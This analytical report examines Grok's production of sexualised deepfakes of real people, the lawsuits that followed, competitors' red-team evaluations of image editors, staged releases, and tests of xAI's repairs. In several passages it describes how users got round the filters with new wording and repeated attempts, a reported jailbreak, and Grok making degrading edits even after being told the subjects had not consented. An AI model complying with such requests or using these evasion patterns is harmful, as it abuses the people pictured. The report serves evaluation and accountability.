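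In a second class action, Lieff Cabraser's *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), three young people from Tennessee allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. The allegation is overstated, because xAI's rules banned sexual content involving minors, and the law firm itself lists such a ban as a standard safeguard.

OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that a survivor of child sexual abuse has since sued xAI, alleging that Grok used real images of the abuse to generate new ones. xAI told the Commissioner that it uses hash lists of known CSAM. If the allegation is true and the original images were on those lists, the check either failed or didn't cover the route the user took.

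The lawyers' best evidence comes from the system prompts that xAI publishes for Grok, which are standing instructions the model receives before any conversation. One version, which Berger Montague quotes, placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions did. According to Lieff Cabraser, a version from November 2025 instructed Grok to assume good intentions and not to infer from words such as "girl" that a person was under 18. A separate instruction prohibited CSAM. The permissive instructions are dangerous when a user attaches a photograph of a real girl, though they may suit fiction about adults. It isn't known how far they influenced @Grok's edits.

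### The companies' case

xAI and X Corp. reject the Commissioner's conclusions. They say that they never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes and that they had rules, filters, moderation and reporting channels in place before December, which "adversarial users" then deliberately evaded. They also say that they are taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images and act immediately when they learn of them. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a ban on sharing these images and a procedure for having them removed.

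Part of this defence is fair, because testers can't anticipate every phrase that millions of people will try, and even a well-tested filter would have missed some abuse. xAI could reasonably have said that testing would not have found obscure code words. But AI Forensics found that plain requests were enough, so a tester with a few ordinary photographs would probably have discovered the problem within hours. Public reports in May 2025 about @Grok undressing people had also given xAI examples to start from.

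In its updated PIA, X Corp. claimed that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its response protocol. The Commissioner disagreed because the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical limits.

X and xAI agreed to report on plans that xAI was exploring, including "expanding" its pre-release evaluations. That word, which is the Commissioner's, implies that xAI already did some evaluations, but not that any involved photographs of people. The companies also said they already had formal processes for anticipating privacy problems with new products, and promised an update within six months of the June findings, by about mid-December 2026.

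### Did the companies miss the risk or accept it?

One explanation is that the companies failed to foresee this abuse. xAI focused its tests on written requests and catastrophic harm, and assumed in its PIA that offenders would be isolated. Its staff seem to have thought of @Grok as a convenient new way to use an existing product. An organisation with few safety specialists could make all these mistakes without anyone deciding that the abuse was tolerable.

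The other explanation is that people in charge knew about the danger and released the tools anyway. Lieff Cabraser alleges that Musk and other decision-makers knew Grok would be able to produce CSAM once it could make explicit images of adults. The firm makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a plaintiff can't yet prove. It also cites an August 2025 post in which Musk defended the "spicy" mode by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax videotapes. The lawyers think he was referring to the wider availability of pornography on VHS, the format that won. The post suggests a commercial motive for allowing adult content, but it doesn't show that Musk wanted users to undress people without their consent.

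There were warnings before the crisis. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, dates the use of @Grok for sexual deepfakes of real people to the summer of 2025. In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city alleges that output of these images "exploded" after the release of Grok 4.1 in mid-November, which would have given xAI six weeks' notice. However, the city gives no counts for November, and the available totals place the steep rise at the end of December.

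Before release, xAI most likely accepted a risk it had badly underestimated, and it then did not revise its estimate as warnings arrived. It named sexual exploitation in its PIA and judged that occasional deepfakes were a low risk, so it knowingly accepted some abuse. In August it also withheld the "spicy" setting from uploaded photographs in its app, which shows that someone there understood the particular danger of editing photographs of real people. But no public evidence shows that anyone at xAI expected millions of images.

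The decision to keep the editor running after 28 December is harder to excuse. By then the companies knew what users were doing, yet @Grok's image tools stayed open to everyone for another eleven days, during which Musk posted bikini pictures of his own. Failing to foresee the abuse can't explain the delay, though confusion about how to fix the problem may explain some of it.

If their cases proceed, plaintiffs may obtain the full PIAs, the approvals for each release and the logs of any image tests, which could settle much of what remains unknown. If the logs show that testers asked Grok for revealing edits of clothed women and that it made them, xAI released the editor knowing that it would do this. If the logs contain only written requests about weapons and crime, xAI did not test whether Grok would make such edits.

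## How other developers have tested and staged image editors

xAI has published no tests of its image editor, but several competitors have described how they test theirs. Their documents contain useful methods and some real numbers, though none of the numbers shows how often an editor will undress a woman in an uploaded photograph when a user asks.

The table compares two OpenAI documents with two from other companies. The OpenAI documents are the March 2025 addendum on ChatGPT's "4o" image tool and the September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5. The others are Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), and Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which describes tests of FLUX.2, a family of image models that anyone can download.

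| Question | 4o image generation | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did safety tests include uploaded pictures? | Yes, some | Apparently, since "image-based requests" are one type | Not stated | Yes |
| Whose photographs? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which harms have results? | Erotic, violent or hateful content, and illicit instructions | Nine categories, with real people under "Other" | None | NCII and CSAM |
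| Over how many turns? | "Conversations" of unstated length | Not stated | Not stated for safety | Not stated |
| Who tested? | OpenAI and outside red-teamers | OpenAI, by automated evaluation | Google's specialists and separate evaluators | Cinder, an outside firm |
| Are safety results for editing separate? | No | No | No results | No |

A company may have done more than it published, but these details affect what a result means. If testers used pictures of celebrities, a filter that recognises famous faces could block their requests but allow the same edits to pictures of people who aren't famous. If each test stopped after one request, it would miss users who ask for a little less clothing each time.

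### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI described its methods most fully in March 2025. After internal tests, it asked outside red-teamers, from its own network and from the data company Scale AI, to try to get around the safeguards. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test. It also used software to generate thousands more conversations, some with uploaded pictures and some without.

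In the red-teamers' test, the filters on prompts and finished pictures let the system produce a forbidden picture in 4.5% of cases and blocked 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, forbidden pictures fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. If the test contained equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable requests, letting the chat model refuse blocked about five more acceptable requests for every forbidden picture it prevented.

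The red-teamers supplied 364 examples for erotic content. With every safeguard on, the system broke the rules in 2.1% of cases and refused 11.6% of acceptable requests. OpenAI said it had "heightened safeguards" against NCII and sexual deepfakes but gave no separate figure for them, so the results do not distinguish nude images of invented people from edits that undress a real person. A third test, meant to resemble everyday use, contained only text prompts, so it could not include requests to edit a photograph.

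Neither of OpenAI's two cards from 2026 gives an over-refusal rate or mentions outside testers. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its new model's greater realism could make sexual deepfakes of real people more convincing, and it added the combined check of photograph and prompt. But it grouped its results for "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" into a category called "Other", along with religious figures, satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and requests based on images. The main version of the model showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of the prompts in that category. If it did much worse on photographs of real people than on the rest of the category, the combined rate would not show it.

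Sexual content has its own category, but it is small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, though its percentages fit a total of 193. If that total is right, the previous model showed four forbidden pictures and the main new version showed one. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant. With one failure in 193 attempts, the new version's true failure rate on similar prompts could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3%.

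Google publishes far more about the quality of its edits than about their safety. For the June card, people compared pictures from competing models side by side, and Google converted their preferences into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. It reported scores for ten kinds of editing, including changes to characters and to groups of up to five. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists tests of "virtual try on", which normally means showing a person in different clothes. A company that runs such tests could use similar photographs to test whether its model refuses when it should.

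On safety, the June card describes red-teaming by specialist teams, checks by evaluators outside the development team, and a review before release. It lists rules against harassment and sexually explicit content but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), a card from February, follows the same pattern and refers readers to the card for the underlying language model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. That card reports changes in safety on "text to text" and "image to text" tests. The model replies in writing in these tests, so one that does well on them may still make harmful edits to photographs.

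Outsiders can't tell whether Google's private tests are thorough. By late 2025, users were making revealing edits with both Google's and OpenAI's chatbots.

### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test that generated 3,112 images from prompts written to produce forbidden pictures in every category OpenAI tracks. An AI grader judged each image ten times. The consensus was that 685 images (22.0%) broke the rules and the other 2,427 were harmless.

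OpenAI then worked out which of the 685 its safeguards would have stopped. It reported separate totals for the prompt check and the image check, and the number that only the prompt check caught. Readers can use these figures to calculate how many forbidden pictures would have been caught by both checks, by only one, or by neither. The table also covers "thinking mode", in which the system reasons about the request before making a picture.

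| Which check would have caught the picture? | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 469 | 173 |
| Image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Neither | 27 | 58 |
| **All forbidden pictures** | **685** | **464** |
| **All pictures generated** | **3,112** | **6,944** |

To get its headline result for standard mode, OpenAI added the 2,427 harmless pictures to the 658 forbidden ones that at least one check would have caught:

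safe outcomes = (2,427 + 658) ÷ 3,112 = 99.1%

Two checks are most useful when they fail on different pictures. The image check missed 87 of the 685 and the prompt check missed 156. If those failures were unrelated, both checks would have missed about 20 pictures:

685 × (87 ÷ 685) × (156 ÷ 685) ≈ 20

They actually missed 27, so some pictures were probably hard for both. In such cases, a developer that multiplies its safeguards' error rates will overestimate their combined strength.

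Thinking mode produced few forbidden pictures because OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. The company had to rerun the same prompts to collect enough failures to study. Of the resulting pictures, 6.7% broke the rules, but the checks blocked most of these, so 99.2% of outcomes were safe. Standard mode had almost the same overall safety rate, though its checks missed only 3.9% of forbidden pictures, compared with 12.5% in thinking mode. If users found a way to make the thinking model comply more often, its checks would block a smaller share of the forbidden pictures than those in standard mode.

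In either mode, someone who tried 100 prompts like these would get about one forbidden picture on average. OpenAI stresses that it chose difficult prompts that don't represent normal use. The test therefore can't show how many abusive pictures the service delivers in a week.

It also doesn't show how well the safeguards protect people in photographs. Suppose 40 of the 685 forbidden pictures were revealing edits of real people and accounted for 20 of the 27 misses. The safeguards would have missed half of those edits while catching 96.1% of forbidden pictures overall. OpenAI could rule this out by publishing the same table for only the edits of people.

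Results from different tests are also hard to compare. When OpenAI retested Images 2.0 as a baseline for its September card, the system showed forbidden pictures for 1.64% of prompts, nearly twice the 0.87% implied by the April figures. The company doesn't explain the change, which could come from different prompts, a stricter grader or a different way of counting. A buyer comparing one company's April figure with another's September figure could choose the less safe editor.

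### Tests that try to undress someone

Black Forest Labs gives the clearest account of attacks that start from a photograph. It hired Cinder to test each of its five FLUX.2 models before release. The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts across these models and several competitors' models to try to produce NCII and CSAM, although the law restricts testing for CSAM. Some prompts were only text, while others included pictures and asked the model to undress a clothed person, make someone look younger, or combine several people or pictures into prohibited content.

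Human reviewers classified the results. They counted a picture as potential NCII if it showed someone undressed and that person was still identifiable from the prompt, the input picture or general knowledge. Considering both exposure and likeness suits an image editor well. It isn't clear whether the reviewers counted a bikini as undress. They also recorded how a model avoided a harmful result, for example by ignoring the instruction or cropping the picture, and this helped the company adjust its training.

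Black Forest Labs had Cinder test early and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. Additional training had reduced the vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% by the time of release. The company says it considered these tests when deciding to release the models.

Black Forest Labs also reports that its models had over ten times fewer vulnerabilities than other popular downloadable models, including ones developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But it gives only relative results, measured against the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A tenfold difference could mean 5% instead of 50%, or 0.5% instead of 5%, and the risks of releasing the model to the public would be very different in each case. The results also combine attacks that used photographs with attacks that used only text, and models that could do only one kind of task faced only that kind of attack.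 Black Forest Labs competes with these companies and chose the tester, so an independent repeat would be useful.

### Holding back part of an editor

When a test reveals a weakness, a developer can release most of an editor and hold back the dangerous part. OpenAI did this in 2022 with DALL-E 2, an early image model that could also edit. To limit deepfakes, the company rejected uploads containing realistic faces. It lifted the ban that September, saying it had built better ways to detect and respond to misuse. It also said that users missed trying out clothes and hairstyles on themselves, and that a reconstructive surgeon had used the tool to help patients picture their results.

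OpenAI has since loosened other limits. Its DALL-E models had measures meant to block all pictures of public figures. In March 2025 the company began allowing pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out, citing the value of satire and education. Its video app Sora 2 at first rejected uploaded pictures of realistic-looking people, although users could record their own likeness and let others use it. OpenAI later accepted such uploads with a declaration of consent, which made the app more useful for family pictures but removed a limit that software could enforce.

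When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it set a stricter limit for children by blocking all edits to uploaded photographs of them. The company said it would study whether it could safely allow such edits later. Under this limit, the system doesn't have to judge whether a request is abusive, but it would also block harmless edits, such as making a child's coat blue.

A safeguard specific to children requires software that can recognise a child. OpenAI tested its classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. It recognised 97% of these and missed about 33. One in five of the pictures it labelled as children was a mistake, for instance a young-looking adult. OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label too many pictures as children rather than too few, because wrongly refusing to edit a 25-year-old's picture does less harm than sexualising a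 15-year-old's.

In 2026, Google held back a different ability, which was changing what people say in a recording. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), its video editor can do this, but Google restricted it "for now" while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. Users also had to record themselves speaking a series of numbers before the system would create an avatar of them, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Press accounts differ on whether avatars were available at launch. The headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* adds that Google had held them back.

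The clearest withdrawal of 2026 was X's restriction of @Grok's image tools in January, after they had produced millions of pictures. The companies had not announced beforehand what level of abuse would make them act.

### What makes a stage gate

Companies often release a product gradually for reasons that have little to do with abuse. Google began moving its picture editor to a new model on 16 November and expected the change to take up to three days (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). The Decoder reported that selected ChatGPT users, apparently only in the United States, had Images 2.0 before OpenAI launched it. Gradual releases like these can reveal crashes and overloaded servers while few people are affected. But if each step depends only on how much time has passed, the release will continue however many people misuse the editor.

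A stage gate makes each step of a release depend on evidence. The developer states what users can't yet do, chooses a measure, decides in advance what result would justify lifting the limit, and keeps a way to restore it. For example, an image editor might refuse all edits that leave a person wearing less until tests show that, without the limit, less than a set share of abusive requests would succeed. If abuse later rose above a second set level, staff would restore the limit without first having to debate how serious the problem was.

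| Release | Stated limit | Published measure | Published threshold | Way to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4o image generation, 2025 | No edits of realistic children | Classifier's accuracy | None | OpenAI can keep or restore the limit |
| Gemini Omni Flash, 2026 | Restricted changes to speech | None | None | Google can keep or restore the limit |
| FLUX.2 | No release before outside tests | Relative number of vulnerabilities | None | None for downloaded copies |
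| Nano Banana 2.1 in Google Pics, 2026 | None beyond the schedule | None | None | Google can restore the older model |

OpenAI's limit for children comes closest, because the company published both a firm rule and a relevant measurement. But OpenAI didn't say how accurate the classifier would have to be, or what else the company would need to know, before it allowed such edits. That matters because staff who choose a standard after seeing the results will be tempted to accept whatever the product achieved, especially if they have already promised a launch date.

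Developers already set thresholds for other dangers. OpenAI tested its September image models against its "High" thresholds for help with biological or cyber attacks. It found that they reached neither, but it still applied the biological safeguards as a precaution. xAI had a numerical limit for answers about biology and chemistry. Neither company has published a comparable limit for revealing edits of real people, even though counting such edits is easier than judging whether a diagram would help someone make a weapon.

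A threshold is only useful if the test is large enough to show whether a model meets it. With about 193 sexual prompts, OpenAI could not have shown that its failure rate was below 0.5%, even if every prompt had produced a safe result. A developer that wants a strict standard for edits of people therefore needs many more tests of those requests specifically, not just a large total across all categories.

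The measure also has to suit the way people reach the editor, because developers would learn almost nothing about a private app from strangers' complaints. Moving an editor from an app to a public account should require passing a separate check.

### What staging costs and what it can miss

Limits take useful features away from people who would never abuse them. Under OpenAI's rule for children, a parent couldn't remove a stranger from the background of a daughter's birthday picture. The surgeon's patients had to do without DALL-E 2 while it rejected faces. Some users will also move to a competitor with fewer restrictions, so a careful developer can lose business without preventing all the harm.

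A developer can reduce this drawback by withholding only edits that make people look more sexual or leave them wearing less, which would still allow the birthday picture and the blue coat. The wait need not be long either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists new or updated cards for image models in September and November 2025 and in February, June and October 2026. A company that releases models this often could hold back one kind of edit until the next release and offer the rest immediately.

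The first users may also behave differently from later ones, which is a harder problem. They may not want to risk losing their early access, or may just be curious about the technology. A small group of testers can also miss rare abuse. Suppose 1,000 testers each make 20 edits, and one request in 100,000 would be abusive after a full release. Even at that rate, the 20,000 test edits would contain an average of 0.2 abusive requests, with an 82% chance of none. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and the same rate there would mean 40,000 abusive requests every week.

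A trial that produces few abusive requests is weak evidence that an editor is safe, because few abusers take part. Red-teamers can compensate by deliberately sending thousands of abusive requests, so the decision to release should depend on their results as well as on what ordinary users do. Neither trials nor red-teaming can fully predict a trend like the one on X, where people copied requests they had seen succeed. To handle such trends, the developer needs to widen access in steps, watch how fast abusive requests grow, and be ready to stop within hours.

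None of this helps much with a model that people can download. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that it can't withdraw every copy if someone discovers a vulnerability after release. People can also save abusive pictures from a hosted editor and share them after the developer has fixed the fault, but the developer can at least stop the editor from making more.

For downloadable models, the main check has to come before release. Black Forest Labs filters sexual material out of its training data and then trains the model to resist abusive requests, so some protection is built into the model. Its *FLUX.2 dev* model card says that the company assessed NCII and CSAM risks before release. The company also supplies filters, and the licences for its most capable downloadable models require people to use them. Two of its smallest models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no such requirement.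 The company expects its lightweight models to be the most widely used on people's own computers, though it found the fewest vulnerabilities in them.

Someone who ignores a licence can remove the filters, and someone with suitable pictures can train away the model's resistance to abuse. Cinder's evaluation could not directly measure how easy this retraining would be. Black Forest Labs expects it to be harder than with other models, but that prediction should be tested before release, because the release cannot be reversed. The company could pay a few trusted specialists to retrain the model for abuse, then see how many pictures and how much computing time they needed.

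Black Forest Labs also compared its models with others already available, reasoning that a release adds less danger if people can easily get something worse. This reasoning is fair for any single release, since someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a colleague will probably choose the easiest tool. But if every developer compares its model with the worst one available, none of them has to meet a fixed standard. A developer could publish the comparison and still set a maximum failure rate for its own model, whatever its competitors have released.

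## Whether the repairs to Grok worked

Because xAI runs Grok on its own servers, it could change the editor for every user at once, which the developer of a downloadable model cannot do. xAI changed Grok repeatedly from January 2026. The surge in sexualised pictures on X subsided, but Grok continued to make revealing edits of real people, especially for users who asked in private.

### What changed, and where

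X Corp. and xAI began "sweeps", searches for abusive pictures and the requests behind them, when X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December. They did not change what Grok would accept until 8 January, eleven days later. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada obtained dates for most of the early repairs and a list of later ones that the companies had made or begun by June.

| Date | Change | Where it applied |
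|---|---|---|
| From 28 December | Sweeps for abusive pictures and requests | Not specified |
| 8 January | Refusal of requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people | @Grok |
| 8 January | Image tools for paying subscribers only | @Grok |
| 14 January | The same refusals, for paying users too | Grok on X and Standalone Grok |
| Undated, early response | Refined classifiers for moderation | Not specified |
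| 16 and 22 January | Stricter guidelines for safety staff | X |
| By June | No images for free users in the "Imagine" section, and a cap in the chat section | Standalone Grok |
| By June | Better detection of clothing requests and pictures of minors, and updated live monitoring | Not specified |
| By June | More active searches for abusive pictures | Social media sites |
| By June | A filter that considers the context of a request | Still in development |

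During those eleven days, staff could remove a picture only after other people had had a chance to see it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of three million sexualised images, or about 270,000 a day, covers almost exactly the same period. New filters take time to build, but xAI could have switched off @Grok's image tools in the meantime, since the account had operated without those tools until March 2025. The company said in a November statement that it "acted promptly", as quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). The dates better support the Commissioner's description of the response as "insufficient and untimely".

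The sweeps may have cleared part of the backlog. By 15 January, 71% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were no longer on X, although users may have deleted some themselves. The other 29% were still up at least a week after Grok posted them, which is a serious failure. X Corp. also told the Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. That number depends on how many people noticed a picture and complained, so it doesn't measure how much abuse remained.

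### What fell on X

The best evidence of improvement comes from AI Forensics. About half of the @Grok images it sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with under 10% on 13 and 14 January. The number of such images probably fell more steeply than the share, because most users could no longer ask @Grok for pictures.

xAI introduced the refusals and the subscriber limit on the same day, so it is harder to tell which one reduced the number of abusive pictures. Suppose 1,000 people a day asked for a revealing edit, 5% of them were subscribers, and Grok accepted 80% of the requests. The subscriber limit alone would cut the number of abusive pictures from 800 to 40 a day, even if Grok still accepted 80% of the requests it received.

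However, the limit would also have cut harmless requests. If free and paying users had asked for the same mixture of pictures, the share showing minimal attire would have stayed at about half. It fell by at least four-fifths, so the refusals probably caused much of the drop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because subscribers may have asked for different things and bad publicity may have put some people off.

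Some abuse continued in public. Fontana and colleagues confirmed an average of about 41 cases a day in February and March among the conversations they collected. They studied only conversations in which @Grok had produced an image, so their figures don't measure how many similar requests it refused.

AI Forensics found far more explicit pictures on the private routes, Grok's website and app, including some of full nudity and sexual acts. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates the analysis to mid-January, around when xAI says it extended the refusals to those routes.

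xAI still allowed some adult content, so an explicit picture doesn't necessarily mean that a repair failed. On 14 January Musk wrote that, with the adult setting on, Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reproduces the post in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*. Full nudity and sexual acts went beyond what Musk described, even for invented people. AI Forensics also reported that, as of 19 January, it was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors. It passed the pictures to French regulators.

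### X's claim that violations halved

In March, X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the early repairs had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that the starting figure was unclear. If X started from three million images in eleven days, half would be about 136,000 a day. If it started from 1,000 a day in late January, when the restrictions were already in place, half would be 500 a day.

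The number of violations X records also depends on how thoroughly it looks for them. If Grok made 10,000 abusive pictures in one month and staff found 20% of them, X would record 2,000 violations. If X recorded half as many the next month, Grok could have made only 2,000 abusive pictures, of which staff found half, and abuse would have fallen by 80%. But Grok could also have made 10,000 again, of which staff found only 10%, and abuse would not have fallen at all.

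X's claim is surprisingly modest compared with AI Forensics' finding that the share of images showing minimal attire fell by at least four-fifths. X may have counted a narrower kind of violation, or started counting after the worst days. The claim would be useful only if X published the two totals, the dates they cover, its definition of a violation and the share of pictures that staff or software checked. xAI gave the Commissioner no measurements for Standalone Grok.

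### Nine reporters and their own photographs

Nine journalists, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, ran the most informative test of what Grok would still do. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February, reports that Grok made sexualized images even after users warned that the subjects did not consent. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the method in detail.

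The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed. They made up stories in which the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't agreed to any editing, and asked Grok to put those people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

| Round | Requests | Sexualised pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
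| 14 to 16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 and 28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 requests that Grok met in the first round, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. Grok therefore met at least 76% of the requests with that warning (31 of 41, if all ten unsuccessful requests also carried it). In 17 of the 45, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague was a survivor of childhood abuse and had not consented to the pictures. Grok made them anyway, and kept making them after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

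These requests should have been easy to refuse because their wording openly described abuse, and commercial image editors in Yang and colleagues' benchmark responded mainly to the wording of an instruction. xAI's explanation that users hid their intentions behind innocuous terms can't account for these failures. Its filters may have checked for forbidden sexual terms but not for statements about consent, though the test can't confirm this.

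The reporters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any pictures, so chatbots could clearly refuse such requests in January 2026. They might not have refused a mildly worded request, since users had obtained revealing edits from ChatGPT and Gemini only weeks before.

Over the two rounds, 24 of the 98 requests did not produce a sexualised picture of the right person, but Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a general error message or produced a picture of somebody else, apparently invented. Safeguards may have caused some of these outcomes, since a picture of an invented woman in a bikini does not sexualise the woman in the photograph. But a server fault would also have counted as a failure to comply, so the 24 cases may overstate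 how often Grok's safeguards worked.

### Whether Grok improved between the rounds

A fall from 82% to 67% looks like progress. Reuters could not determine whether it came from a change in the model, a change in policy or randomness. A standard calculation gives a sense of how much chance could explain. It assumes that nothing changed between the rounds, so both had the same underlying rate of success:

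shared rate = (45 + 29) ÷ (55 + 43) = 74 ÷ 98 ≈ 75.5%

Two rounds with the same underlying rate would still usually give different percentages. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points

The observed difference was 14.4 points, about 1.6 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Researchers commonly require a probability below one in twenty before treating a difference as established. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3.

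The real uncertainty is greater because the calculation treats the requests as independent, when some were follow-ups in the same conversation and all came from the same nine people. The two rounds may also have contained different mixtures of easy and difficult requests. The reporters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

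Some first-round requests may also have reached Grok before the repairs were complete, because the round began on 14 January, the day xAI says it extended the refusals to the private routes. The second round, two weeks later, doesn't have this problem. Grok complied in 29 of that round's 43 attempts, so its true compliance rate on similar requests was probably between 53% and 80%. The test therefore can't establish that Grok improved in late January, but it does show that Grok still complied with a large share of openly abusive requests after the repairs.

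The British regulator Ofcom called the announcement of the repairs "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. Officials in Malaysia and the Philippines responded by lifting their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, then announced an investigation on 26 January.

### Inconsistent results later in the year

In July, researchers at the security company Mindgard got sexual and violent pictures from Grok with a method that had also worked on ChatGPT. However, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the method. Virginia's investigators also got inconsistent results from Grok in November, shortly before the state sued the companies, according to Popular AI.

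Inconsistency may seem reassuring, since it means that Grok refuses at least some of the time. But a user can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an editor accepts 10% of abusive requests, a user who keeps trying has a 65% chance of getting the picture within ten attempts and an 88% chance within twenty. Locking the account after three attempts would reduce the chance to 27%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. They are not fully independent, because a filter may block the same words every time, but a user can change the words.

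A developer therefore has to respond to patterns of requests as well as to each request. xAI says that when people try to break its safeguards, it takes measures "including actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*). These measures can prevent a picture only if the company acts between the first refusal and the first success, which may be minutes apart.

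Grok may also change between tests, as Nasery and colleagues suspected it did in June. A journalist who gets ten refusals on Monday can't conclude that Grok will refuse on Friday or would have refused the week before.

### Why abuse got past the repairs

From 8 to 14 January, @Grok had new refusals that the Grok app did not yet have, so someone whom @Grok had refused could edit the same photograph in the app and post the result on X. Repairing @Grok first still made sense, because its public replies did the most harm.

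The rules also differed by country. xAI told the Canadian regulator that the January refusals covered all three routes and all users. But according to The Independent's account of the public announcement, X blocked sexualised images in public posts and added further restrictions only in unspecified places "where such content is illegal". If the software applies those restrictions according to the user's location, they may not protect a woman in a country that bans such pictures from a man who edits her photograph in a country that doesn't.

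Another weakness was that the companies kept adjusting their filters to wording they already knew about. The workarounds that the Centre for Information Resilience found were in use the day after @Grok's refusals began. According to Rankin, Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users openly traded ways around the limits and that the companies failed to close them promptly. In its November statement, xAI said it keeps "testing and adjusting" its protections as abusers change tactics. Any developer has to do this to some extent, but when a filter depends on known phrases, each new phrase works until the developer blocks it.

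New wording can't be the whole explanation, since the Reuters reporters said outright that the people in the photographs had not consented. Their results suggest that the filters also let through too many requests whose meaning was clear.

The subscriber limits had a different flaw, which was that they changed who could ask for an edit but left the same filters to decide which edits to allow. Virginia says in its lawsuit that charging for access "simply made that generation profitable". That may overstate the effect, because a subscription also pays for many other features and nobody has shown how many people subscribed to make such pictures. A fee probably discourages people who would join in a cruel joke only if it were free, and they seem to have made up much of the surge. But it will do little to deter someone determined to humiliate a former partner.

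US state officials raised the same problem in January. North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced that 35 attorneys general were demanding that xAI stop Grok from making non-consensual sexual images and remove those that remained. According to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*, the coalition wanted safeguards that did more than put the creation of such images "behind a paywall". It also wanted X users to have an easy way to stop @Grok from editing their pictures, which would have blocked edits requested by both subscribers and free users.

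The companies have also described the aim of the repairs differently. In January, X announced changes to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, a statement that Virginia now calls misleading. In a November statement quoted by Silverman, the company said its protections were designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". That aim is narrower than the company's newer written rules. An image editor could meet it and still put a fully clothed colleague in a bikini, as Grok did for the reporters.

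## What the law forbids testers and requires of developers

The Reuters journalists who tested Grok used photographs of themselves and one another, and they didn't ask for nudity. They could not safely have run the same test on photographs of children, because a tester who gets an AI image editor to produce CSAM may commit a crime, even if the test is meant to prevent such material. Regulators have only begun to decide what testing a company must do before it releases an editor.

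### How a test can become a crime

In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute CSAM, including AI-made images, as the government explains in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. One test could involve all three. If a tester uploads an ordinary photograph of a girl and asks for a sexualised version, and the safeguards fail, the tester has created and possesses an illegal image, and may have to send it to a colleague for grading. Software could grade and delete the image before anyone saw it, but the tester would still have created it.

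Careful wording doesn't remove a tester's legal risk, because a request for a mild edit may not produce a mild picture. A tester can commit an offence by producing criminal imagery inadvertently, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), a statement from a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed.

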